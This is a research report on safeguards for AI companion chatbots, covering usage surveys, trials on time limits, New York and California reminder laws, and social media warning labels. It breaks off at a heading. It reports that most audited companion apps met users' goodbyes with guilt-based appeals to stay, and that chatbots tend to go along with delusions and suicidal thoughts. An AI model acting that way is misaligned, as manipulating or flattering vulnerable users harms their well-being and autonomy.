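# Shutdown, Warnings and Time Limits for AI Companion Chatbots

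## Companion chatbots and the three kinds of safeguard

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. People treat these systems as friends, confidants, romantic partners or sources of comfort, and some companies sell them for that purpose. Replika is an app that offers an artificial friend or partner. Character.AI is a platform where people chat with characters that other users have created, including fictional heroes, boyfriends, mentors and therapists. After several deaths, including those of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, lawmakers and courts began to ask what operators, the companies behind these products, owe their users. Most of the answers so far involve warning users, limiting their time or shutting something down.

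A chatbot can count as a companion without being labelled one. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, yet it can hold a long, open-ended conversation and respond warmly to personal troubles, which is much of what a companion does. Nguyen, Li and colleagues note in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) that some users deliberately steer general assistants into a relationship. A user's stated purpose is also a poor guide to whether a chatbot is a companion. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,131 American adults on Character.AI. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner".

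### How many people use them

The best figures for American adults come from a survey of 5,119 people that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, ran in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults use chatbots and 44% use ChatGPT. Only 4% use chatbots for companionship, though that would be around ten million people, and 10% use them for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). The share using them for emotional support falls from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over, and the share using them for companionship falls from 7% to 1% (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

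Estimates of how many teenagers use companion chatbots depend heavily on what the survey asks. Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. A few months earlier, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, had made the news by reporting that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month. Much of the gap probably comes from how the surveys defined use. Common Sense Media included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions, and its 72% included teenagers who had tried one only once. Pew's figures are the safer guide to how many teenagers turn to a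 chatbot for support.

Companion use looks at least as common elsewhere. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom used AI as a companion. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used one. That figure counts homework help as well as friendship, so it measures little beyond exposure.

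### Who the vulnerable users are

Debates about safeguards often concern "vulnerable users". The phrase covers at least five groups, each facing different risks.

Minors get the most attention. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that among children aged 9 to 17 who use AI, 37% have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of those children sometimes feel AI understands them better than most people do. Still, only 5% of all children surveyed would take such a problem to a chatbot first.

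Isolated people are harder to classify, because a chatbot may both comfort a person and put them at risk. In that survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. Gallup found a similar link among young people with AI companions. Neither survey can establish whether loneliness leads people to use chatbots or chatbots make them lonelier.

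For people in suicidal crisis or prone to delusion, the danger is more immediate and comes from the reply itself. Chatbots tend to go along with what a user already believes. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) cites research in which that tendency extended to delusions and suicidal thoughts. It also cites a 2025 Stanford University study that found chatbots at the time were often ill-equipped to respond to suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania.

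Older people rarely use chatbots for company, as the Pew figures show, but those who do may be more susceptible to emotional dependence. This means relying on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that the user finds hard to reduce or that harms other parts of life. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, older participants tended to finish more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). The result was small and exploratory, and the average age of the sample was about 40.

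### The safeguards and what each one assumes

Every safeguard is based on a claim about cause and effect. If that claim is false, the safeguard can work exactly as specified without protecting anyone.

| Measure | What happens | Harm it aims to prevent | What must be true for it to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning: non-human reminder | During use, a notice states that the user is talking to an AI and not a person | Attachment that grows out of a false impression | Forgetting that the chatbot is artificial causes the attachment |
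| Warning: break reminder | A notice suggests stopping for a while; the user can ignore it | Long stretches of use that the user never intended | Users lose track of time and can stop once prompted |
| Warning: warning label | A fixed statement of risk appears on the product or at its entry | Uninformed use, especially by children | Users or parents do not know the risk and would act on it |
| Time limit: session limit | The service stops responding after a set period of continuous use | Dependence, loneliness, lost sleep | Long sessions cause the harm, and users do not simply switch to another chatbot |
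| Time limit: daily limit | The service stops responding once total use in a day reaches a cap | The same harms, built up over many short sessions | Total hours cause the harm, and again users do not switch |
| Shutdown: conversation cutoff | The system ends or locks one conversation, for example when a user mentions suicide | Replies that deepen a crisis or supply a method | Carrying on is more dangerous than stopping, and the system can recognise a crisis |
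| Shutdown: access removal | A group of users, such as minors, loses a product or feature that others keep | Harm to people who cannot use it safely | The product harms that group on balance, and the operator can tell who belongs to it |
| Shutdown: service withdrawal | A companion, a model or a whole service disappears for all its users | Harm from a system too dangerous to keep running | Users are better off without it, even counting the loss |

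People use "shutdown" for all three of the last measures, even though they hurt different people in different ways. A conversation cutoff lasts moments but may leave someone alone when they most need support. Zhu and colleagues list distress from abrupt refusals among the known side effects of safety features. An operator's crisis protocol, its procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicide or self-harm, can cut off the conversation, or keep it open and point the user to a helpline.

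Access removal takes the chatbot away from a whole group, including members who were doing fine with it. It also depends on age assurance, which means establishing or estimating a user's age. Every method of doing this will shut out some adults and let in some children. Service withdrawal is hardest on the users who were most attached. Nguyen and colleagues recount that when the companion app Soulmate closed, some of its users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Users may also bear such a loss when an operator withdraws a service for reasons unrelated to safety.

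### Time limits: do hours of use cause the harm?

The OpenAI and MIT trial looks at first like good evidence for a cap. Its 981 participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Early in the trial and at the end, participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences).

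Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers controlled for their earlier scores. The link was steepest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness.

But the researchers set only a five-minute minimum for everyone and let participants decide how much longer to talk, so heavy and light users may have differed in ways the questionnaires missed. A participant whose marriage starts to fail in the second week, for example, will probably be lonelier by the fourth, and may well talk to a chatbot more in the meantime. Ending the conversation after ten minutes would not help the marriage. A cap helps only if time spent with the chatbot is itself harmful, and the trial's correlation could appear even if it isn't. Fang and colleagues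 acknowledge that they cannot establish causation here.

Participants also spent very little time with the chatbots, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes, well below a limit of one hour a day. American children who use AI on a given day spend about an hour with it, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. Any cap that legislators are likely to set would restrict people whose use is far above the range in this trial. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

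The randomised part of the study suggests that a chatbot's design matters as well as the time people spend with it. People given the engaging voice used the chatbot longest, at 6.16 minutes a day against 4.35 for text users. Yet they were less dependent on it than text users at equal lengths of use, though this advantage faded as daily use rose.

A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), has the comparison group that this one lacks. It randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The analysis covers the 155 who finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a questionnaire score for things like belonging and satisfaction with time spent with others), or in how they rated the activity's effect on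 their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

Because participants were randomly assigned to use the chatbot or not, this result is evidence about cause and effect. Ten minutes a day for three weeks probably does no great social harm to the average adult. The result is weaker evidence about anyone else. A sample of 155 can easily miss a small effect, and the participants were paid to take part rather than seeking out a companion themselves. Neither trial compared people told to use a chatbot for three hours a day with people told to stop after one. An experiment could settle whether time limits help by recruiting people who already spend hours with a companion, capping use for a random half of them, and comparing how the two groups are doing a month or two later.

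Total time may also be the wrong thing to limit. Among the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall. But those who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, and this link was stronger when they used the chatbot intensively. These are also correlations, so the direction of cause is again uncertain. If they reflect an effect of the chatbot, an hour of fantasy adventure and an hour of confiding in a simulated partner carry different risks, but a daily limit treats them the same.

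Nguyen and colleagues argue that reliance becomes overreliance when it turns compulsive or exclusive, or when it erodes the user's autonomy, and they set no threshold in hours. They found at least one sign of overreliance in 63.2% of 114 conversations from Replika and Character.AI, but visible harm in only 10.5%. They propose that operators step in gradually, as worrying patterns recur and compound. This is more precise than a time limit, but it requires operators to monitor intimate conversations closely.

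### Reminders: does forgetting cause the attachment?

A break reminder works only if the user would stop when prompted, and some people clearly would not. Zhu and colleagues analysed posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction, and found that trouble with self-regulation was the most common kind of problem. People who post about their addiction already know that they use the chatbot too much. They are an extreme group, though, and a reminder might still help someone who has just lost track of time.

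The case for reminding users that a chatbot is not human rests on the assumption that people grow attached because they forget what they are talking to. Guingrich and Graziano did not test reminders, but they measured how much participants attributed humanlike qualities, such as consciousness and agency, to Replika. Participants who did so more reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, and more positive ones (a correlation of 0.71 by day 21). The separate social health score showed no such link, so the benefit may exist mainly in the users' own estimation. Even so, the finding fits poorly with the expectation that a less humanlike chatbot is healthier for its users.

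The trial also hints at where the humanlike impression comes from. Wanting company on the first day predicted it (a correlation of 0.40), but loneliness on the first day did not. A notice on the screen does not change how much someone wants company. People can also see a mind in something without being confused about what it is. The control group attributed some humanlike qualities to the word games, presumably without believing that the games were people.

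## Reminders that the chatbot is not human: New York and California

New York was the first American state to write rules specifically for companion chatbots. The rules mainly require a crisis protocol and reminders that the chatbot is not human. Maine, Texas and Utah already had laws requiring AI chatbots to disclose that they were AI, according to the law firm Davis Polk's guide *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* (2025). New York's rules passed with the state budget in May 2025, as Article 47 of the General Business Law, and took effect on 5 November. California followed on 1 January 2026 with Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), whose reminder rule started out almost the same as New York's but ended up much narrower.

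### New York: every user, every three hours

The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires operators to give both adults and children a "clear and conspicuous" notice at the beginning of any interaction with an AI companion, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The notice can be spoken or written, and must state that the user is not communicating with a human.

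The law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, defines an AI companion fairly narrowly, as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking emotional questions unprompted and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Replika easily fits the definition. ChatGPT is a harder case because OpenAI could argue that it designed and markets a general assistant. Someone who gets such an assistant to play a romantic partner might therefore never see New York's notice.

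Some accounts of the law make the notice sound harsher than it is. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) says the notice must tell users that the AI is a computer program unable to feel human emotions. Higley's *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (2026), an interview published by Michigan State University, gives much the same description. The enacted section does not require this, and an operator can comply with "You are not talking to a human." That message is much milder than a statement that the AI has no feelings, especially for someone who has just confided in a companion.

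The harder problem is that, as Davis Polk notes, the law does not specify how to determine when one interaction ends and the next begins. Suppose someone uses a companion app from 7 p.m. to midnight, stopping for 15 minutes at 9 to eat and again at 11 to take a phone call. If the operator treats the evening as one interaction, the user sees a notice at 7 and another at 10. If the operator treats each pause as the end of an interaction, no interaction lasts longer than two hours, so the user never sees the three-hour notice.

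Under the section, the opening notice "need not exceed once per day", so three short interactions in one day require only one. The user who comes back at 9:15 has already had it. On this reading, a single message at seven o'clock covers all five hours. An operator that wants to show as few notices as possible therefore has a reason to count even a brief pause as the end of an interaction.

Lawyers who advise operators describe the rule differently. Cunningham, Witt and Acheson (2026), in *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, read it as requiring one notice a day, plus one every three hours if the interaction continues, and tell operators to determine for themselves how often to give it. Mitrani, in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, describes the duty as daily notices "or" three-hourly ones. Neither guide addresses how long a pause must be to end an interaction.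 The legislature could fix this by counting total minutes of use in a day, or by treating an interaction as over only after, say, an hour of silence.

The attorney general enforces the law. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement* (2025), the attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation and seek civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to the state's suicide prevention fund. Mitrani adds that the law gives users no explicit right to sue. Because the maximum is daily, the total penalty depends heavily on how courts count violations. If a missing notice is one violation however many users it affects, a full year without notices would cost an operator at most about $5.5 million. A large company could afford that, but would find a court order harder to ignore.

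According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), Kentucky was the first state to take a chatbot company to court when it sued the company behind Character.AI.

### California: from every user to known minors

The Senate's version of SB 243 would have given California a rule as broad as New York's. It required a notice at the start of any companion chatbot interaction and at least every three hours after that, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. The draft of 3 July 2025 still required these notices for every user. The Assembly then made amendments that "significantly narrow the requirements", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), and passed the amended bill by 59 votes to 1 in September.

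The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires operators to notify adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot was human. Operators need not repeat this notice. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is interacting with AI. At least every three hours in a continuing interaction, it must also remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. A later California statute, Adam's Law, replaces these rules for minors. SB 243 also requires a notice, visible to everyone, that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

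California does not define a "continuing" interaction either, so a teenager who takes short breaks could miss the three-hour notice just as the New York user did. The notice also combines a suggestion to take a break with a reminder that the chatbot is AI, so if some teenagers log off when it appears, nobody will be able to tell which message persuaded them.

The narrowing is hard to reconcile with the reasons lawmakers had given for the bill. A coalition of trade groups led by TechNet, which represents technology companies, objected in July that general-purpose models were much less likely to confuse anyone about whether they were bots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *SB 243* (2025) that the bill was about "emotionally intense, potentially harmful relationships", not confusion, and cited a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT. Yet the enacted test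 for adults is whether the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human. An adult who loves a chatbot while knowing that it is software is the sort of user the committee had in mind, but SB 243 does not entitle her to a reminder.

Minors get the recurring notice only if the operator knows their age, and SB 243 does not require the operator to find out. A 14-year-old who enters a false birth year may well get the adult version. New York avoids this problem by notifying all users.

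The Assembly's amendments also removed the July draft's requirement that operators take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from encouraging more use. That requirement might have helped the break reminder work. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with manipulative messages such as appeals to guilt. The audit found that these tactics significantly increased engagement. Without the requirement, a teenager who accepts the suggestion of a break and says goodnight may find the chatbot begging them to stay.

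California leaves enforcement of SB 243 largely to users. Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. TechNet's coalition called this overly punitive because a glitch that delayed one notice could expose an operator to a lawsuit. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) largely answers that objection by explaining that "injury in fact" means concrete harm, such as a worsened mental health condition. A user therefore could not sue merely because a notice failed to appear.

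The committee also expected the $1,000 minimum to matter little, because anyone with a real injury would probably have larger damages to claim. But the minimum could matter more if courts count each missing notice as a violation. An injured teenager whose chatbot omitted a hundred notices could then claim $100,000 without proving a loss of that size. It would be difficult to show that the missing reminders caused the injury, which requires some evidence that reminders prevent harm.

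A company could also challenge the reminder as compelled speech under the First Amendment. The Judiciary Committee thought the July version would probably survive, though courts might consider how often the notice had to appear. The committee relied on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 case that lets the state require factual, uncontroversial disclosures if they reasonably relate to a substantial government interest. It identified that interest as preventing user confusion, so evidence that users are not confused would weaken its argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, opposed other parts of the bill on free speech grounds, but the objections quoted by the committee do not address the reminder.

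### How the twelve state laws differ

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

All twelve require a clear disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, but they differ on when it must appear. Some states require it at the start of an interaction, while others require repeated or persistent notices during long conversations. Several are stricter when the user is a minor. New York and Rhode Island impose no extra duties for minors, but MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) reports that New York's legislature passed a bill in June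 2026 that would require operators to use age assurance.

Washington goes furthest because operators there will have to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states apply this rule only to minors. Such a rule helps because a banner every three hours may not do much good if the chatbot keeps insisting that it is a real person.

### Would a reminder weaken the attachment?

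Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat in the New York State Assembly, argued for the notice in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025). He said that people tend to anthropomorphise whatever they interact with, so even when they know they are talking to an AI, they start to treat it as a human and react emotionally as they would to one. He argued that a reminder interrupts that process, and with it the development of feelings for the machine.

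Bores thinks that users in a long conversation still know they are talking to a chatbot but think about it less, and that a notice can remind them. His argument is harder to refute than the simpler one that people get attached because they mistake the chatbot for a human.

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, doubt that reminders will help. They explained why in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Their firmest point is that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions are artificial and become strongly attached anyway. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that they base this on multiple studies.

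An experiment in a different setting supports their view of what users know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on 1,500 people who discussed a public policy with a chatbot whose task was to persuade them. Some saw a label identifying the chatbot as an AI, others saw a disclosure of its intent to persuade, and a control group of 509 saw neither. When the researchers asked whom they had talked with, 98% of the control group chose "AI chatbot", as did 99% of each of the other two groups, so the label could have informed very few people. However, the participants were discussing policy, not having a romance with a custom character, and they had no particular reason to want to believe that the chatbot was a person.

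The same experiment suggests that people don't remember notices reliably. About a fifth of those who saw the disclosure of intent failed to recall it correctly, and 29.5% of the control group remembered an AI label they had not been shown. A court deciding whether a notice appeared would therefore do better to check the operator's logs than to ask the user. But the disclosure of intent did make the chatbot less persuasive. Perhaps a notice has more effect when it tells users something they don't know, such as how an app tries to keep them talking.

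A few users do believe the chatbot is human. The privacy committee's analysis describes a Belgian man who came to believe that a chatbot called Eliza was a real person, and who died by suicide after a long involvement with it. A reminder would at least tell such a user the truth, although someone that deep in a delusion may not believe it. Reminders could be worth having for these rare cases even if they did nothing for everyone else.

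People can become attached to a partner they know is artificial. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers used steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, to make an AI more or less inclined to seek a relationship. Participants talked to it over several weeks and answered questions about "the AI", so they knew what it was. The relationship-seeking versions increased every measure of attachment, including how sad people felt when conversations ended. For reducing attachment, this makes changing the chatbot's behaviour more promising than changing what users believe about it.

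Labeling a conversation partner as human or AI affects how close people feel to it. The most relevant experiment is *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. In its first study, researchers told participants that they were talking to a human, whether or not that was true. Closeness rose by an estimated 1.16 points after conversations with the AI and 1.10 after conversations with real people. In deeper, more personal conversations, it rose by 1.33 with the AI and 1.07 with humans. The paper found that the AI had an advantage only when participants thought it was human.

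A 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* similarly found that AI can help people feel heard but that an AI label weakens the effect (cited in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, 2026).

This is probably the best evidence for Bores's position, but it is indirect. In a labelling experiment, one group believes it is talking to a person and another believes it is talking to a machine, so the results show how much a false belief adds to closeness. A Replika user who sees New York's notice already believed they were talking to a machine. Bores needs evidence about what happens when people who already believe this are reminded of it.

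Disclosure also seems to matter less to people who already want an AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human listener. The researchers then gave some of them their choice and others the opposite, and told everyone which partner they had. The chatbot and the human listeners were both instructed to be supportive and empathetic, and each conversation lasted five minutes. The AI gave better support than a human only to people who had chosen it, but talking to it shifted people's preferences whether or not they had chosen it. Nearly all companion users have chosen an AI, so a disclosure at the start probably has little effect on them, good or bad.

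No published experiment seems to have tested the three-hour notice itself. In the studies of labels and disclosed partners, people learn the information before or during a fairly short conversation. A message that interrupts an intimate conversation after three hours could work quite differently. The notice might also reach rather few people. The privacy committee cites a statistics website's figure of around two hours a day for the average Character.AI user. If that is roughly right, the average user would not see a second notice even if they did all their chatting for the day in one sitting.

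Operators could easily test what the notice does. New York's rule is a minimum, so a company could lawfully show the notice every three hours to half of its users there and every hour to the other half. It could then compare how long people kept talking, how often they came back, and how they scored on a questionnaire about emotional dependence a month later. Researchers could also compare the two states, because on an app that does only what each state requires, adults in New York get recurring notices and adults in California don't. But the operators hold the data, and neither law requires them to publish it. The annual reports that California requires from July 2027 cover crisis referrals and protocols, not reminders.

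### Could a reminder do harm?

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminders may be useless and could even deepen the attachment they are supposed to prevent. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human, since they expect that it won't judge them, tease them or spread their secrets around school or work. Confiding tends to increase emotional closeness, so reminding users that the chatbot is artificial might encourage them to reveal more and become more attached.

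Some evidence supports the first step. *From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on how people respond to machines, describes a study in which users disclosed less in counselling sessions when the chatbot had a humanlike visual cue. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* likewise notes that giving a counselling chatbot human characteristics can reduce how much people tell it. In the steering experiment, participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68.2 across all conditions, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 41.9 and 49.5. This fits the idea that people open up readily to an AI, although the figures include no comparison with a human listener.

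Campos-Castillo told Higley that decades of research support the second step, from confiding to closeness. But nobody has shown that a reminder makes people disclose more, so the claim that reminders strengthen attachment is still a conjecture, though a reasonable one. Someone who already confides in a chatbot because it isn't human may have no more to reveal after being reminded of that.

Their second worry is that reminders could cause distress. Laestadius warns that telling an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human may make them "feel even more alone". The researchers draw on work about a "bittersweet paradox", in which people get real comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it is artificial. This sadness has been documented in people who already knew the chatbot was artificial, but it is unknown whether a reminder makes it worse, or for how long. The effect could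 be brief, or the reminder could come when someone is most upset. The researchers expect less risk when the conversation is less emotional.

The most serious possible harm also has the least evidence. Campos-Castillo suggests that reminding a suicidal person that the companion cannot be reached in this reality might lead them to think of leaving this reality to join it. She notes that one young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. She also cites reporting on two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots, both of whom had repeatedly written a phrase from an online community about "shifting" to alternate realities. But she acknowledges that outside stress and mental health problems could have driven both the chatbot use and the interest in shifting. These cases show that some vulnerable users have imagined joining a chatbot, but not that a reminder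 gave them the idea or led anyone to act on it.

Even a handful of cases can justify a precaution that is easy to take. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on the wording and timing of reminders, including when an operator should hold one back, but they do not ask lawmakers to abandon them. Both states already require operators to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, so a system that detects such a message could delay the next reminder while it refers the user to a crisis line. New York's law has no exception for this, so an operator that delayed a reminder past the three-hour mark to protect a user in crisis would risk a penalty of up to $15,000 a day.

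## Health warning labels: from social media to chatbots

The reminders in New York and California appear during use, at times that depend on how long the conversation lasts. A warning label states a risk, usually before someone starts using a product, and does not depend on what the user is doing. SB 243 requires operators to provide both reminders and a label disclosing that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors".

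The notice must appear on any app, website or other format that people use to reach the chatbot. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the law doesn't specify the notice's form or timing. The California Legislature also left out the phrase "clear and conspicuous", which it used for the reminders, so a line of small print on the sign-up page might be enough.

A parent who does find the notice won't learn which minors it means or what might happen to them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* summarises it as a disclaimer that companion chatbots may not be suitable for minors. The actual wording is weaker because it refers to "some" minors, so any parent can assume it is about other people's children.

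A federal bill from October 2025, the GUARD Act, would require chatbots to tell users that they do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. This disclaimer covers what the product can do and doesn't mention any harm to health. The labels that do name a harm are for social media.

### The social media labels

In June 2024 Vivek Murthy, then US Surgeon General, called for warning labels on social media. He cited research indicating that prolonged use can worsen mental health, according to OPB's *Mental health warnings on social media?* (2025). A national requirement would have needed an act of Congress, but several states passed their own laws.

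Minnesota's law applies to users of all ages. The Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Statutes* (2026) requires a conspicuous label each time someone opens a social media platform. The label disappears only when the user leaves or acknowledges the potential for harm and chooses to continue.

The legislature left the wording to the Minnesota Department of Health, which has written two versions of its *Minnesota Social Media Mental Health Warning Label Guidelines*. The first, from February 2026, offered about forty labels. Some were blunt, such as "This platform is designed to keep you scrolling." Others gave advice, such as setting a time limit or staying off the app for an hour before bed.

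On 1 June the Minnesota Department of Health (2026) replaced them all with one. It opens with a statement that the state requires the message, then reads "Some studies have shown that too much social media use is linked to" anxiety, depression and harm to diet, sleep and body image. It ends with a crisis line number. The new message omits the earlier blunt statements about the platforms and the practical advice.

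By then Minnesota was facing a lawsuit from NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, YouTube and X. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenged the label law before it took effect on 1 July. The judge did not block the law, so it is in force, but the attorney general agreed not to enforce it immediately, to give the court "breathing room", as MPR News (2026) reported.

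California's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 56* (2025), known as AB 56, specifies the label's wording, which attributes the warning to the Surgeon General. According to the label, social media may benefit some young users but has links to serious mental health problems, and nobody has proved that it is safe for them. A legislature could not simply reuse this wording for chatbots, because Murthy's warning was about social media.

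AB 56 also specifies the warning's size, duration and timing. When a user first opens the platform each day, the warning must fill at least a quarter of the screen for ten seconds, unless the user closes it. After three hours of use that day, and at least once an hour after that, it must fill three quarters of the screen for 30 seconds, and the user cannot skip it. An earlier draft required 90 seconds, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Platforms need not show the warning to anyone they have reasonably determined to be over 17.

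The later displays make AB 56 a mixture of label and reminder. Short breaks weaken SB 243's reminders, but AB 56 counts total active use across the day, so a teenager who stops for dinner does not restart the clock. The governor signed both bills on the same day.

New York's S4505 requires warnings about addictive features, according to *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label* (Mion, 2026). NetChoice asked the governor to veto the law, saying in a letter that it would also require timer notifications and that the harm was not scientifically proven. The group sued on 13 November 2026, before the law took effect. In *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026), it objected to "state-scripted" messages. NetChoice is also asking a federal court to strike down AB 56.

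### When can a state force a company to carry a warning?

The First Amendment restricts laws that make people speak as well as laws that silence them. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates a particular message. The state must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard.

Commercial speech gets less protection. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to most of it, which means the law must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. The *Zauderer* test is the easiest for a state to pass, and the California committee relied on it for SB 243's reminders. It applies only to commercial statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and they must not unduly burden the company.

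A label's chances in court therefore depend largely on whether the court considers it commercial and its content factual and uncontroversial. One appeals court has defined an "uncontroversial" statement as one whose truth is not open to good-faith scientific dispute and which is not an integral part of a live political or moral debate.

In November 2025, Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked a state law that would have required platforms to inform minors about social media's effects on health and the developing brain (*Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). Platforms could have complied by showing minors a pop-up after a total of one hour's use in a day, or during use between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeating it every half hour.

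Martínez found that the required message was not an advertisement and did not refer to a particular product, and that the platforms had no economic motive to give it. Colorado argued that the whole relationship between platforms and users is commercial, because platforms sell users' attention to advertisers. Martínez replied that platforms also select and arrange other people's posts, which the Supreme Court treats as expression. He applied strict scrutiny and found that the law would probably fail it.

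The argument about economic motive is too broad, because cigarette makers have no economic motive to print cancer warnings, yet courts still treat those warnings as commercial speech. The dispute is now on appeal in the Tenth Circuit, where 43 states and the District of Columbia have asked the court to reverse the order. They argue that the law is justified even under strict scrutiny.

Minnesota is trying to win on both questions. Its *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that signing in is a transaction because users give a platform their data and attention in return for access, so a label at that point resembles a warning at a shop counter. The closest precedent it cites is from Maryland, where an appeals court upheld a county's requirement that gun shops hand out pamphlets on suicide prevention and gun safety.

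Minnesota concedes that studies "have not definitively proven a causal relationship" between social media and poor health. It argues that the correlation is beyond serious dispute and that its label states only this correlation. NetChoice answers that the subject is "highly controversial" and under "intense scholarly and social debate", as MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026) reports.

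Minnesota's argument works much better for the June label than for the February ones. The February wording "Social media use may negatively impact your mental health" suggests that the platform causes the harm. The June wording, that "some studies have shown" a link, is true even if unhappy people simply spend more time online. But someone deciding whether to let a child use an app wants to know whether the app causes harm, so the wording that is easier to defend in court is less useful as a warning.

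### Two labels for a chatbot

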